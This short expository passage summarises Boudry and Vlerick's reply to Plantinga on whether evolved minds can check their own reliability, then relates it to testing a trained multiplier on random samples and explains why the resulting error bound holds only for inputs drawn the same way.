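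Boudry and Vlerick reply that people can use instruments, mathematics and one another's criticism to find mistakes in their unaided judgement, and so become reliable on subjects that had no effect on their ancestors' survival. Evolutionary theory is an example, since it contradicts the intuition that species are fixed. Plantinga would object that anyone who checks their thinking this way has to trust the mind they are checking. That may be a serious problem for someone who doubts all their beliefs at once, but it is less serious for someone who doubts one method and can compare its predictions with what they observe.

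Engineers can run such comparisons on a trained system, but usually only on a sample. There are about 8 × 10^39 pairs of 20-digit numbers, so nobody could test a multiplier on all of them. If it gets 1,000 randomly chosen pairs right, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 0.3 per cent. That figure applies only to pairs chosen in the same way. If users mostly enter numbers with long runs of zeros, the error rate for them could be much higher.
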